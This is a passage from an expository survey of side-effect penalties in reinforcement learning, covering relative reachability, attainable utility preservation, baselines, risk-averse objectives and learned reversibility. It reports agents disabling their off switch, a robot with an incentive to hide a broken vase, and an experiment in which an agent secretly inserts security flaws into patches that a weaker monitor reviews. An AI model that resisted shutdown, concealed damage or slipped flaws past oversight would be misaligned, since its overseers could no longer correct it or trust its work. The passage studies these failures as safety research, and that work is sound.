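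Applying the penalty on every trip does not widen this range. The egg stays broken too, so its penalty also grows a hundredfold, and the workable weights now lie between 0.4 and 1. The limit is still about 1 in 400. Designers who follow the usual tuning method lower the weight until the robot cooks, so they end up with the same trade-off under either baseline. The recurring penalty looked much stronger in the table only because the weight stayed at 30.

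Taking a small risk is sometimes reasonable. Anyone who picks up a vase to dust it might drop it, and a robot that refused every such risk would be useless. If the vase were really worth 15 to its owner, in the same units as the time saved, the robot would be right to brush past it. But designers choose $\beta$ for the behaviour it produces, usually without knowing what is in the room. The fact that a weight stops the robot from walking straight into a vase is not evidence that the vase is worth 15 to its owner.

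### Wrong probabilities and missing losses

The robot in the example knows the true value of $p$, and its penalty includes the loss of the vase. A robot with a wrong estimate or an incomplete penalty can behave the same way, but the two errors need different remedies. A robot that estimates $p$ by counting breakages will put it at 0 after 50 safe passes, and the chance of 50 safe passes in a row is about 60% when the true risk is 1% per pass. More experience or a more cautious estimate would help that robot, but not the one in the example, which already knows $p$. If the state description leaves out the vase, a better estimate doesn't help because $L$ is 0.

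The agent can also misjudge whether a loss is permanent. In their 2018 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues built the reachability function from what the agent had seen. They first treated every state as unreachable from every other, then updated the shortest known paths after each step. This method assumes a deterministic environment. Suppose that glue mends a broken vase one time in ten and that a failed attempt turns the pieces to dust. After one lucky repair, the method would score the whole vase as 0.99 reachable from the broken one, although the true figure is about 0.1. The penalty for breaking the vase would then almost disappear.

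### When other people's actions are random

Chance also affects the baseline. In the case described earlier, a person comes in 10% of the time and knocks over the vase. The table gives the undiscounted relative reachability penalty in four situations, counting only the vase's condition. In the average baseline, the vase is intact with probability 0.9. The specific counterfactual is what would have happened that day if the robot had done nothing.

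| What happens | Average baseline | Specific counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| The person breaks the vase and the robot is idle | 0.45 | 0 |
| The person stays away and the robot breaks the vase | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| The person is about to break the vase, but the robot breaks it first | 0.45 | 0 |
| The robot stops the person and the vase survives | 0 | 0 |

With the average baseline, the robot receives the same penalty whether it breaks the vase or the person does. At $\beta = 30$, an idle robot expects a penalty of $0.1 \times 30 \times 0.45 = 1.35$ for the person's possible accident, so it would lock the door if doing so reduced its reward by less than 1.35. The specific counterfactual removes this incentive, but it also lets the robot break a vase without penalty if the vase would have broken anyway, which is the familiar problem of a default outcome that already includes the loss.

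The 2020 method of Krakovna and colleagues has a related difficulty. It rewards the agent for a possible later task only when both the agent and an imaginary reference agent, which starts from the baseline state, have reached the goal. This prevents interference in deterministic worlds, but the formula treats chance events as independent for the two agents. Suppose the later task is to open a cupboard whose lock jams permanently half the time. If the agent does nothing beforehand, the probability that both succeed is 1/4. If it oils the lock, so that the cupboard is sure to open for it, that probability rises to 1/2. The agent therefore has a reason to oil the lock even though nobody asked it to.

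Fixing the random seed solves both problems inside a simulator. The random outcome at the cupboard is then the same for both agents, so the idle agent also gets its reward with probability 1/2, and oiling the lock gains nothing. Krakovna and colleagues therefore suggest a stricter definition, under which an agent has an incentive to interfere if doing nothing is not its best policy once the seed is fixed. The simulator has to tie each random number to a particular event, such as whether the person comes in. If it took the numbers in order from a single list, an extra random event caused by the robot could change what the person does.

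Krakovna called the proposal "not very satisfying" on AXRP because the real world has no seed to fix. Even in a simulator, a fixed seed would show what caused a loss but would not stop the robot from brushing past the vase. The robot doesn't know the seed when it acts, so it still faces a 1% chance of breaking the vase and gives that risk the same weight as before.

### Losses that cost the agent its future

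A risk-neutral agent can be very careful about a permanent loss if the loss ends its own rewards. In *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States*, Chen (2026) studied an agent whose state is a single number, such as a sum of money. If the number falls to 0, the agent can do nothing more. At each step it chooses between a safe action, which changes the number by a fixed amount, and a risky one, which raises or lowers it at random. Its reward is the change in the number, so it has no built-in dislike of risk.

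In one growing environment, the safe action adds 1. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and otherwise subtracts 30, for an average gain of 5.1. The optimal policy takes the safe action in the 30 states closest to 0, where a single loss would ruin the agent. A loss from any higher state leaves the agent above 0, so this policy never leads to ruin.

The same reasoning leads the agent to gamble in a declining environment. Suppose the safe action subtracts 16, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and otherwise subtracts 50, for an average loss of 18. The agent takes the risky action in the 16 states nearest ruin, because the safe action still leads to certain ruin, only more slowly, and a win would delay it. Chen solved 495 versions of the problem, and in all 69 declining ones the agent gambled in the states nearest ruin. An agent trained by Q-learning for 500,000 episodes,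 without knowing the probabilities, reproduced both patterns. The model has only one dimension, two actions and one boundary.

Unlike Chen's agent, the robot with the vase keeps earning after the loss. Suppose instead that the owner switches the robot off for good if it breaks the vase, and that there is no impact penalty. The robot earns 1 per trip, or 1.1 if it brushes past. Always walking around is worth 100, and always brushing past at a 1% risk is worth about 55, so the robot walks around. But this deterrent is also finite, and the robot brushes past again if the risk is below about 1 in 1,000. The threat of being switched off also gives the robot a reason to hide the pieces. And if the owner is going to switch the robot off soon anyway, the threat is weaker because the robot has little future reward to lose.

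Uncertainty about people's future wishes also does not reliably make an agent avoid irreversible actions. Mayer (2024), in *Irreversible Actions in Assistance Games with a Dynamic Goal*, tested this in small games in which a robot helps a human whose goal moves between two or four places. An irreversible action permanently removes one of the possible moves, and Mayer measured impact by how often the robot took such actions. When the human acted at random or only approximately optimally, the robot took more irreversible actions as the goal moved more often. When the human acted optimally, the robot rarely took any. This measure leaves out how much each action destroys, so breaking an egg and breaking a vase count the same.

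### Limiting the total probability

Designers can limit the probability of breaking the vase instead of penalizing the break. Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level similarly limits the probability that the agent fails to return home. If the robot's total probability of breaking the vase may be at most 5%, it can brush past five times at a 1% risk each, for a total of 4.9%. After that, it must always walk around the vase.

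The limit has to cover the robot's whole working life. A limit of 1% per trip would allow every pass in the example, and a limit that resets daily would allow a new set of passes each day. The limit also gives the robot no reason to save its passes for something useful, so unless there is also a penalty, the robot would use all five for a gain of 0.1 each. Since a limit on all irreversible changes would rule out making the omelette, designers would have to list the objects the limit covers.

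### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

Risk-averse methods keep the penalty but change how the agent combines possible outcomes. One common objective, conditional value at risk, is the average result over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose the robot makes a single trip with a 0.5% risk of breaking the vase. Brushing past gains $0.1 - 15 \times 0.005 = 0.025$ on average, so a risk-neutral robot brushes past. In the worst 5% of cases, the average result is $0.1 - 15 \times 0.005/0.05 = -1.4$, so a robot that judges by those cases walks around the vase.

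Unlike a higher weight $\beta$, judging by the worst 5% of cases makes a rare loss count twenty times as much without raising the penalty for a certain loss. The loss of the egg is certain, so the omelette is worth $50 - 15 = 35$ in the worst cases as well as on average, and the robot still cooks. Raising $\beta$ twentyfold would have the same effect on the vase, but it would also raise the penalty for the egg to 300, and the robot would stop cooking.

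The agent still accepts a small enough risk. In this example the threshold is about 1 in 3,000, so a robot that applies the rule to each trip separately will take a 1 in 5,000 risk on every trip until the vase breaks.

Risk aversion also protects only what affects the reward. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising risk helps an agent avoid being trapped or damaged, because that lowers its reward, but doesn't discourage it from breaking vases that have no effect on its reward. Risk aversion can help protect them only if the reward includes an impact penalty. They also point out that quantilizers, agents that choose at random among their better actions instead of always taking the best one, still take harmful actions some of the time. If a quantilizer brushed past the vase on one trip in ten, with a 1% risk of breaking it each time, the probability of a broken vase would reach 63%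 after 1,000 trips instead of 100.

### Counting who is worse off

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the probability of harm directly. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a reference action would have given the same person. The agent receives

$$R_t(a) = Y_t(a) - \beta \cdot HR(X_t; a, a'),$$

where $Y_t(a)$ is the outcome of action $a$, $X_t$ is the person's current state, and $HR$ is the harm rate, or the probability that $a$ turns out worse than the reference action $a'$. In their example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two times. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the surgeries leave the patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery only the first time gives 29 and halves the harm rate to 1/4.

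No patient receives both treatments at once, so Li and colleagues have to assume a correlation $\rho$ between a patient's outcomes under the two. Suppose both outcomes follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and surgery is better by 1 on average. By their formula, surgery then harms 24% of patients if $\rho$ is 0, 16% if it is 0.5, and nobody if it is 1. The correlation cannot be estimated from data on actual outcomes, so they recommend trying several values. This is the same problem as with the random seed. A correlation of 1 means that the patient would have had the same luck either way, as with a fixed seed, and a correlation of 0 means separate draws.

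Li and colleagues tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, each covering 60 months. A policy trained only on outcomes had an outcome of 6.063 and an estimated harm rate of 0.268. With weights of 3, 5 and 7 and three values of $\rho$, the harm-aware policies had outcomes between 4.901 and 5.701 and harm rates between 0.065 and 0.130. Their outcomes were 6% to 19% lower than those of the outcome-only policy, and their harm rates were less than half as high. The policy estimated from the treatments in the data did worse than all of these on both measures, with an outcome of 3.345 and a harm rate of 0.383.

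A harm rate can protect a vase only if the outcome $Y$ includes the vase. If $Y$ measures only the time saved, brushing past is never worse than walking around. If $Y$ includes the breakage, the harm rate is 0.01 per pass until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards, so the agent keeps taking the same risk as before. The rate also doesn't measure how much worse the outcome is, so Li and colleagues define a second measure, the harm value, that accounts for the size of the loss.

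They also give an equivalent version without a penalty, in which the agent maximises the outcome while keeping the discounted sum of harm rates below a limit. This is weaker than a limit on the total probability, because discounting makes later harm count for less. With a limit of 0.05, the robot could walk around the vase for 230 trips and then brush past it on every later trip. The robot would stay within the limit and almost surely break the vase.

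### Adjusting the weight after each loss

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, the agent chooses the action with the highest score after subtracting $\lambda$ times a penalty, where $\lambda$ has the role of $\beta$ but adjusts during operation. After each step, the weight changes by

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the loss observed at that step, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the rate of losses that the designers will accept, and $\eta$ is the step size. The weight rises after a violation and falls a little after every safe step. The method assumes that some baseline action never causes a loss, and that a high enough weight, $\bar\lambda$, makes the agent always take it. The total loss over $n$ steps is then at most

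$$\alpha n + \frac{\bar\lambda - \lambda_0}{\eta} + 1,$$

whatever situations the agent meets.

The paper reports a test of the method on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three patches for each problem, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. The penalty came from ten reviews by a weaker model. With targets of 1%, 5%, 10% and 20%, the method chose a flawed patch in 1.3%, 5.0%, 9.7% and 17.0% of cases, respectively. At the 5% target, it solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the most basic patch solved 12.0%, and always taking the most thorough one solved 29.0%, but the most thorough patch was flawed 55% of the time.

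Another experiment compares the adjustable weight with a fixed weight of 0.2 in a gridworld where an agent crosses land inhabited by eight species whose populations are larger in summer. On 70-step summer runs, the adjustable weight led to less harm, 61 against 88. On winter runs it let the agent explore 36 cells instead of 19, but harm rose from 19 to 55. The paper's justification for this trade-off is that fewer animals live in each cell in winter. With summer and winter combined, the adjustable weight led to slightly more harm, 116 against 107, so its advantage depends on how much the exploration is worth.

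The method suits losses that can happen many times. A robot that washes thousands of plates can break a few, become more careful, and settle at an acceptable rate. With a single vase, the weight rises only after the vase is gone. If the robot breaks it on the hundredth trip, its loss rate is exactly 1%, which meets a 1% target, and the rate falls with every trip after that. The guarantee also allows many early losses. If the weight starts at 30, the fully cautious weight is 40 and the step size is 0.3, the bound allows about 34 losses beyond the target. The paper says that controlling a long-run rate is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes, and recommends monitoring individual actions separately for those.

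## Measuring lost goals in place of lost states

Relative reachability penalises the loss of complete states, but people usually have narrower goals, such as keeping one particular vase whole. Attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses such goals instead of states. It penalises the agent when an action changes how well the agent could pursue them.

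The designers first choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, written $\mathcal{R}$. The agent never collects these rewards. It only estimates, for each function $r$, the most it could collect from a state $s$ if $r$ were its whole task:

$$V_r(s) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma_r^k\, r(s_k^\pi),$$

where $s_k^\pi$ is the state $k$ steps later under policy $\pi$. This is the attainable utility of $r$. Krakovna and colleagues write the resulting deviation measure as

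$$d_{AU}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|}\sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \big|V_r(s'_t) - V_r(s_t)\big|.$$

Suppose one function gives a point for every step at which the vase is whole. With $\gamma_r = 0.99$, its attainable utility is 100 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken. Attainable utility also falls to 0 for any function whose reward requires an intact vase, such as one that rewards having flowers in it. A function that rewards the robot for standing by the window is unaffected. If the set contains only the vase function and the window function, breaking the vase gives a deviation of 50.

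Turner and colleagues apply the comparison to each action and rescale it:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

$Q_i(s,a)$ is the best value for the $i$-th auxiliary reward function if the agent starts with action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. Because of the division, multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten does not change the penalty.

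The set need not contain the designers' true goal, which they may be unable to write down. Turner and colleagues rely on links between goals, where one action affects the agent's ability to pursue several of them. Going hiking makes it harder to reach the airport quickly, and a factory robot that spills paint makes every goal that needs a clean floor harder to achieve. If such links are common, an agent that preserves its ability to pursue the chosen goals will probably preserve its ability to pursue the true one.

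### From goals back to states

Relative reachability is a special case of attainable utility. To recover it, designers use one function per state, which gives 1 for that state and 0 for all others, and they count only decreases. Krakovna and colleagues add the condition that the agent can't reach the state again later in the episode. Without it, an agent that could stay in the state would collect a point at every step, and with $\gamma_r = 0.99$ its value would be a hundred times the reachability. Both measures fit one formula,

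$$d_{VD}(s_t;\, s'_t) = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big),$$

where $x$ runs over states or reward functions, $w_x$ is a weight, and $f$ keeps either the losses alone or the size of every change. Designers can therefore choose between states and goals separately from the choice between losses and all changes.

Measuring lost goals instead of lost states can keep the penalty for a breakage from shrinking as more objects break. In the kitchen with three eggs and a vase, suppose each object has its own reward function, which rewards the robot while that object is whole. If values are measured as reward per step, each breakage adds 1/4 to the penalty, however many objects are already broken. The robot then makes the omelette and spares the vase for any weight $\beta$ between 8 and 64. With a fourth egg, the range is 10 to 60, whereas relative reachability had no workable weight. However,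 this approach requires the designers to list the objects in advance.

### Penalising gains as well as losses

AUP penalises an agent for becoming more able to achieve a goal, even one that people want it to achieve. Turner and colleagues justify this by arguing that people must remain able to correct the agent. Suppose a robot will be shut down if it does nothing. It can't collect reward while off, so every attainable utility in the baseline is 0, and disabling the off switch raises them all. A penalty on losses alone is then zero, while a penalty on all changes is large. Penalising all changes also discourages the robot from switching itself off unasked, since that would lower every attainable utility.

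Agents with the decrease-only penalties of Krakovna and colleagues disabled the off switch under the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues found the same failure in a decrease-only AUP agent with the stepwise baseline, so the inaction baseline is not the cause. The failure depends on how the designers model shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that it does not occur in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck but the episode continues.

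The two groups report different results for the starting-state baseline. Krakovna and colleagues report that the agent left the switch on under every penalty with this baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Turner and colleagues report that their AUP agent with this baseline disabled the switch unless $\lambda$ was above 1. The difference may come from the weights, since Krakovna and colleagues searched for the best weight up to 300, while Turner and colleagues used 0.67 for their comparison.

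Mending a broken vase changes the attainable utilities by as much as breaking it did, so a measure that penalises gains as well as losses gives a repair robot the full penalty for doing its job. Krakovna and colleagues therefore warn that penalising gains can deter an agent from desirable changes more than penalising only losses does.

### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner. In Damage, it can bump into a pacing person. Correction has the off switch, and Offset has a vase on a conveyor belt. In Interference, the agent can stop a pallet on its way to a person. The agent earned 1 for completing its task, and a hidden score subtracted 2 if it caused the side effect.

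Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary functions, which gave every state a reward between 0 and 1. The agent learned their values by exploring at random for 4,000 episodes, then spent 2,000 more mostly taking the action it rated best. The discount factor was 0.996. Most of the agents in the comparison also had a perfect model of the world and planned nine steps ahead.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
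|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP with planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without a model | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, decreases only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

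To pass Correction, the agent must leave the switch alone, which means it never reaches its goal. The agent without a model failed there because it compared disabling the switch with only a single idle step. It could still disable the switch on the next step, so the two values were almost equal. Turner and colleagues calculate a penalty of 1 for a function that rewards staying on, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would give $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 250.

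The table is better evidence for the stepwise baseline and a penalty on all changes than for measuring goals instead of states. Relative reachability used the inaction baseline and counted only decreases, and Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests with those two changes. AUP clearly takes less computation, because it needs values only for the chosen functions instead of for every pair of states, and five random functions were enough in Options.

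### Do random reward functions protect the vase?

Turner's doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), again presents it as surprising that randomly generated functions, which carry no information about the correct reward, produce careful behaviour. There is a simple argument that they shouldn't protect a vase. If a function gives more reward for an intact vase, swapping "intact" and "broken" wherever they occur produces a function that favours a broken vase by the same amount. The swap doesn't change functions that ignore the vase. Random functions therefore favour breaking the vase as often as keeping it.

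The reply is that a robot can still break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one, so leaving the vase alone keeps more options open. In the earlier example, breaking the vase lowers the attainable utility of the function that rewards an intact vase from 100 to 0. The opposite function gives a point for each step at which the vase is broken. Its attainable utility rises only from 99 to 100, because the robot needs just one step to break an intact vase. Although equally many functions favour each state, the loss accounts for nearly all of the average absolute change of 50.5.

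This answers the objection to the penalty, but it is less convincing as a claim about robots that actually pursue random rewards. Defenders of the claim say that most such robots would not break the vase immediately, though they might eventually. If only the vase's condition can affect reward and the robots discount the future, half of the robots whose reward depends on the vase would break it at once, because they would lose a point by waiting. An AUP agent doesn't pursue its auxiliary rewards, so it can be careful with the vase even if robots that do pursue them would break it.

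The size of the penalty is a separate problem, which a short calculation outside the papers makes visible. Suppose a robot can reach $N$ states and stay in whichever it likes, and each function gives every state an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The best of $N$ such rewards is $N/(N+1)$ on average. If breaking a vase puts half of the states out of reach, the average loss per step is

$$\frac{N}{N+1} - \frac{N/2}{N/2+1} = \frac{N}{(N+1)(N+2)}.$$

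With two states, intact and broken, the loss is 1/6. In the room with the ledge, which has fifty states, it is only about 0.019, because most functions have a nearly equally good state among those that remain. Relative reachability assigns the same breakage a penalty of 0.5. With ten vases and $2^{10}$ states, the loss under random functions rises from about 0.001 for the first breakage to 1/6 for the last, whereas relative reachability penalizes the first breakage most.

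Half of the functions show no loss, because their best state has a broken vase. The chance that five independent functions all show no loss is 1 in 32, which fits the finding that five were enough in Options. But Options has only one side effect and few states, so success there is weak evidence that five would be enough in a room with ten vases.

### When no state ever recurs

Attainable utility can also work in a chaotic world, where every action, including doing nothing, leads to different exact states and no earlier state ever returns. In the room where each action stirred the air differently, relative reachability gave the same penalty for stepping away as for breaking the vase. The value of a function that rewards an unbroken vase does not depend on the air. Its attainable utility is 100 after a no-op or a step away, and 0 after a breakage. The measure therefore penalizes only the breakage,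 even though the robot's possible futures share no exact state.

Measuring lost goals works only if the designers choose reward functions that ignore the arrangement of air molecules. A random function over exact states rewards particular arrangements of molecules. Each action gives the robot access to a new set of arrangements with new random rewards, so the attainable utility changes about as much when the robot steps away as when it breaks the vase. A function that gives a point for every step at which the robot is switched on avoids this problem, but its attainable utility would change only if the robot disabled its off switch, not if it broke the vase. Attainable utility doesn't require states to recur, but designers still have to decide which differences matter, as they did with Armstrong's bucket of water.

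### Tasks that somebody may set next

One way to choose the functions is to ask what people might want done later. Krakovna and colleagues do this in their 2020 paper, in which the agent earns extra reward for being able to complete a possible later task. As before, $F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$. If $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps from $s$ to the goal state of that task under the best policy, the extra reward is

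$$r_{aux}(s_t) = \beta\, D(s_t) \sum_i F(i)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s_t)}\big],$$

where $D$ is the factor already described, 1 at the last step and $1-\gamma$ before it. If the robot breaks a vase, it loses the reward for every later task with a whole vase in its goal state. Krakovna and colleagues expect simple goals to cover many complex ones, since a robot that has spared two vases can also do a task that needs both.

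In this basic form, the reward makes the agent interfere. Consider a dish of sushi that a customer will eat unless the robot takes it away. Let $F(0)$ be the probability of a later task that needs the uneaten dish, and $F(1)$ the probability of one that needs the dish eaten. For a two-state world of this kind, Krakovna and colleagues show that the robot has an incentive to save the dish if

$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)\,F(1).$$

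With $\gamma = 0.99$, the robot leaves the dish alone only if people are at least a hundred times as likely to want it eaten as to want it saved. A robot that saves the dish can still let the customer eat it later, so it keeps both tasks possible.

The remedy is the imaginary reference agent described earlier, which starts from the baseline state and must also reach the goal before the real agent earns the reward. Whichever agent arrives first waits for the other. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the inaction world, the reference agent can never reach a goal that includes the sushi, so the real agent gains nothing by having saved it. The value of task $i$ becomes

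$$V_i(s_t, s'_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s_t),\, N_i(s'_t))}\big].$$

In a deterministic world the two step counts are fixed numbers, $n$ for the agent and $n'$ for the reference agent, and the value is the smaller of $\gamma^n$ and $\gamma^{n'}$. The difference between $\gamma^{n'}$ and this value is $\max(\gamma^{n'} - \gamma^n, 0)$, which is the loss that relative reachability counts for that state. By the proof already described, this reward never favours interference, because an idle agent gets $\gamma^{n'}$ for every task and no other agent can get more. The proof doesn't extend to worlds with chance events, as the example of the cupboard with the unreliable lock showed.

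Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in the sushi and box worlds, in a room with a vase on the shortest path, and in two versions of Sokoban where the agent collects coins and boxes stand in the way. The Sokoban tasks can't be done reversibly because the coins disappear when the agent collects them. An exact version of the method stored separate values for the later tasks. A second version used a small neural network to estimate the value from a starting state and a goal. The table gives the average number of side effects per episode, or of interferences in the sushi world.

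| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, reference agent, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

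The reference agent removed the interference without adding side effects elsewhere. A reward for reversibility helped only in the vase room. The exact method ran out of memory with three coins, in a world only slightly larger than the others. The network that replaced it still left about a third of the side effects, and the guarantee doesn't cover its approximate values.

### SafeLife

The largest AUP experiment of that period, also from 2020, is in Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli's *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. It used SafeLife, a set of test worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, where the cells of a grid come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. SafeLife adds an agent that moves through the grid and creates or destroys cells. Cells next to the agent cannot come alive or die by the usual rules, so the agent can disrupt a changing pattern just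 by approaching it. The worlds have billions of possible states, compared with dozens in the earlier gridworlds.

Green cells play the role of the vase. The agent earns reward for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones, and the reward does not depend on the green patterns in between. A hidden side-effect score measures how far the green cells at the end of an episode are from where they would have been without the agent. Each disturbed pattern adds about 4 points.

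Turner and colleagues used a single auxiliary function that was not designed to protect green cells. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and recorded what it saw. The researchers used these images to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Theirs compressed each image to a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent a million steps learning how much of this reward it could attain. In most tasks, it then trained on the task itself for 3.9 million steps while the penalty weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

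The comparison agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and had no penalty. The AUP agent used the same algorithm.

| Task | AUP side effects, as a share of PPO's | AUP reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build cells, easy version | 28% | Higher |
| Remove cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build cells among more green patterns | 63% | Lower |
| Build cells while other cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

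A cruder penalty, which counted the cells that differed from the starting state, did better than AUP at protecting green cells while removing red ones, and also in the harder building task without random cells. Almost nothing changes by itself in those tasks, so counting changed cells comes close to measuring the hidden score. But with this penalty the agent consistently earned less reward, and where cells appeared at random it usually earned none, because it was penalised for changes it hadn't made.

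The reason AUP protects crates less strictly than a count of changes does is a bound on attainable utility, which *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* proves. If the agent can surely get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

$$|V_r(s) - V_r(s')| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $\gamma = 0.99$ and two states can each be reached from the other in six steps, no attainable utility can differ between them by more than about 5.9, out of a possible 100. An agent can therefore move a crate and put it back with little penalty. But an irreversible change may alter the values by almost 100 or not at all, depending on the function, so breaking a vase isn't guaranteed to incur a large penalty.

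Nobody has a firm explanation for why one function worked. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns lowers the attainable utility of many different functions, so a penalty based on almost any one of them will reflect the damage. They also suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent towards its task, since the AUP agent sometimes learned faster than the one without a penalty. Neither idea explains why four or eight functions worked worse than one, when adding functions had helped in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues found that autoencoders with more output numbers produced rewards that were harder to learn, and a penalty based on poorly learned values works poorly.

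The results also varied with the worlds the experimenters happened to generate. In separate runs on the easy building task, the usual settings gave 98% of PPO's reward and just over half of its side effects, instead of 28%. In the main comparison, each agent faced the same eight worlds in training and testing. When every episode used a new world, AUP with a sixteen-output autoencoder still reduced side effects without losing reward. A final weight of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights stopped it from moving.

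### Scores in place of values

Recent work keeps the form of the AUP penalty but changes what goes into it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* identifies three limits of the original method: designers must compute the best attainable value for every auxiliary function, they have no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target, and they get no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Its online adjustment of the weight addresses the target and the guarantee. To avoid computing the values, it lets any numerical score $q_i$ take the place of $Q_i$:

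$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i |q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)|.$$

Here $a_0$ is a cautious default action, and a score can come from a smaller language model, a safety rule or a measure of uncertainty. This makes the penalty usable for software agents whose possible states nobody can list in a table. The paper also reports fewer ethical violations with little loss of reward on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games.

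The change also removes AUP's built-in link to permanence. An attainable utility falls a lot after a permanent loss because it sums reward over future steps, and the agent loses reward at every later step. A reviewer's score for a patch or a game move contains no such sum. If the reviewer overlooks that a file has no backup, deleting it can get the same score as moving it to another folder.

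## Learning from experience which actions cannot be undone

The formulas for reachability and attainable utility assume knowledge of where each action leads. A robot in an unfamiliar house doesn't know which of its actions it can undo. Even if it did, it could not store exactly how reachable each situation is from every other. Researchers have looked for less demanding estimates that an agent can learn from experience. Much of this work comes from robotics, where the aim was to spare people from resetting the environment between practice runs.

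### Eleven quadrillion numbers

Exact relative reachability needs a value for every ordered pair of states. Suppose a room has 100 positions for the robot and 20 fragile objects, each whole or broken. It then has

$$100 \times 2^{20} = 104{,}857{,}600$$

states and about $1.1 \times 10^{16}$ pairs. At four bytes per value, the table takes up 44 petabytes, and one more fragile object makes it four times as large.

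Most of the entries are zero because the robot cannot mend anything. An entry is above zero only if every object broken in the first state is also broken in the second. That leaves $100^2 \times 3^{20}$ entries, or about 35 trillion, which still take up about 140 terabytes.

Gathering enough experience would become impractical before storage did. A robot that entered a new state every second would need more than three years to see each state once. The average state has ten broken objects, so the robot would also have to break the objects in every combination, and someone would have to keep replacing them.

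The penalty also needs a baseline state, which Krakovna and colleagues took from a perfect simulator in their 2018 experiments. A simulator for a real house would have to predict what the people in it will do if the robot does nothing.

### A map that starts empty

The agent in those experiments built its table from experience, starting with no links between different states. After a step from $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$, it looked at every state $x$ known to lead to $s_t$ and every state $y$ known to follow from $s_{t+1}$, and applied a shortest-path update:

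$$R(x;y) \leftarrow \max\big(R(x;y),\ \gamma_r\, R(x;s_t)\, R(s_{t+1};y)\big).$$

In the room with forty-nine states, this makes the penalty for breaking the vase the same as the penalty for a step that breaks nothing, assuming undiscounted relative reachability with the stepwise inaction baseline. The robot starts at the middle of the left wall, two squares from the vase, then takes one step towards the vase and a second step that breaks it. After the first step, the robot has never seen a way back to its starting square, so the estimate counts that one state as lost and the penalty is 1/49. After the second step, the only state known to be reachable from the baseline but not from the robot's current state is the one it has just left, so the penalty is again 1/49.

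| Action | True penalty | First time in the room | After touring all 24 intact squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step to an empty square | 0 | 1/49 | 0 |
| Break the vase | 24/49 | 1/49 | 24/49 |

The measure cannot count intact-vase states as lost if the robot has not yet learned that it can reach them from its position. A robot with little experience therefore receives almost no penalty for breaking the vase, and the same penalty for an ordinary step. Once it has toured the room and returned, both penalties are correct, even though it has never broken anything.

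Even after that tour, the robot doesn't know in advance which actions will be penalized, because an agent that uses Q-learning finds out the penalty for an action by taking it. Krakovna and colleagues let their agent act entirely at random at first and reduced the share of random actions to zero over 9,000 episodes. Each episode began with every object back in its place, but a robot learning this way in a house would have to break a real vase to find out the penalty for breaking it.

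A programmer could also easily record the restoration of objects between episodes as a transition by mistake. Broken-vase states would then appear to lead back to intact ones. The update never lowers a value, so the undiscounted penalty for breaking the vase would fall to 0 and stay there.

### A second policy that cleans up

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaces the table with a single check of whether the agent can get back to the kind of state it started in. The agent learns two policies. The forward policy does the task, then the reset policy tries to restore the starting conditions and earns a separate reward for doing so. The two policies alternate, so the agent practises both equally often.

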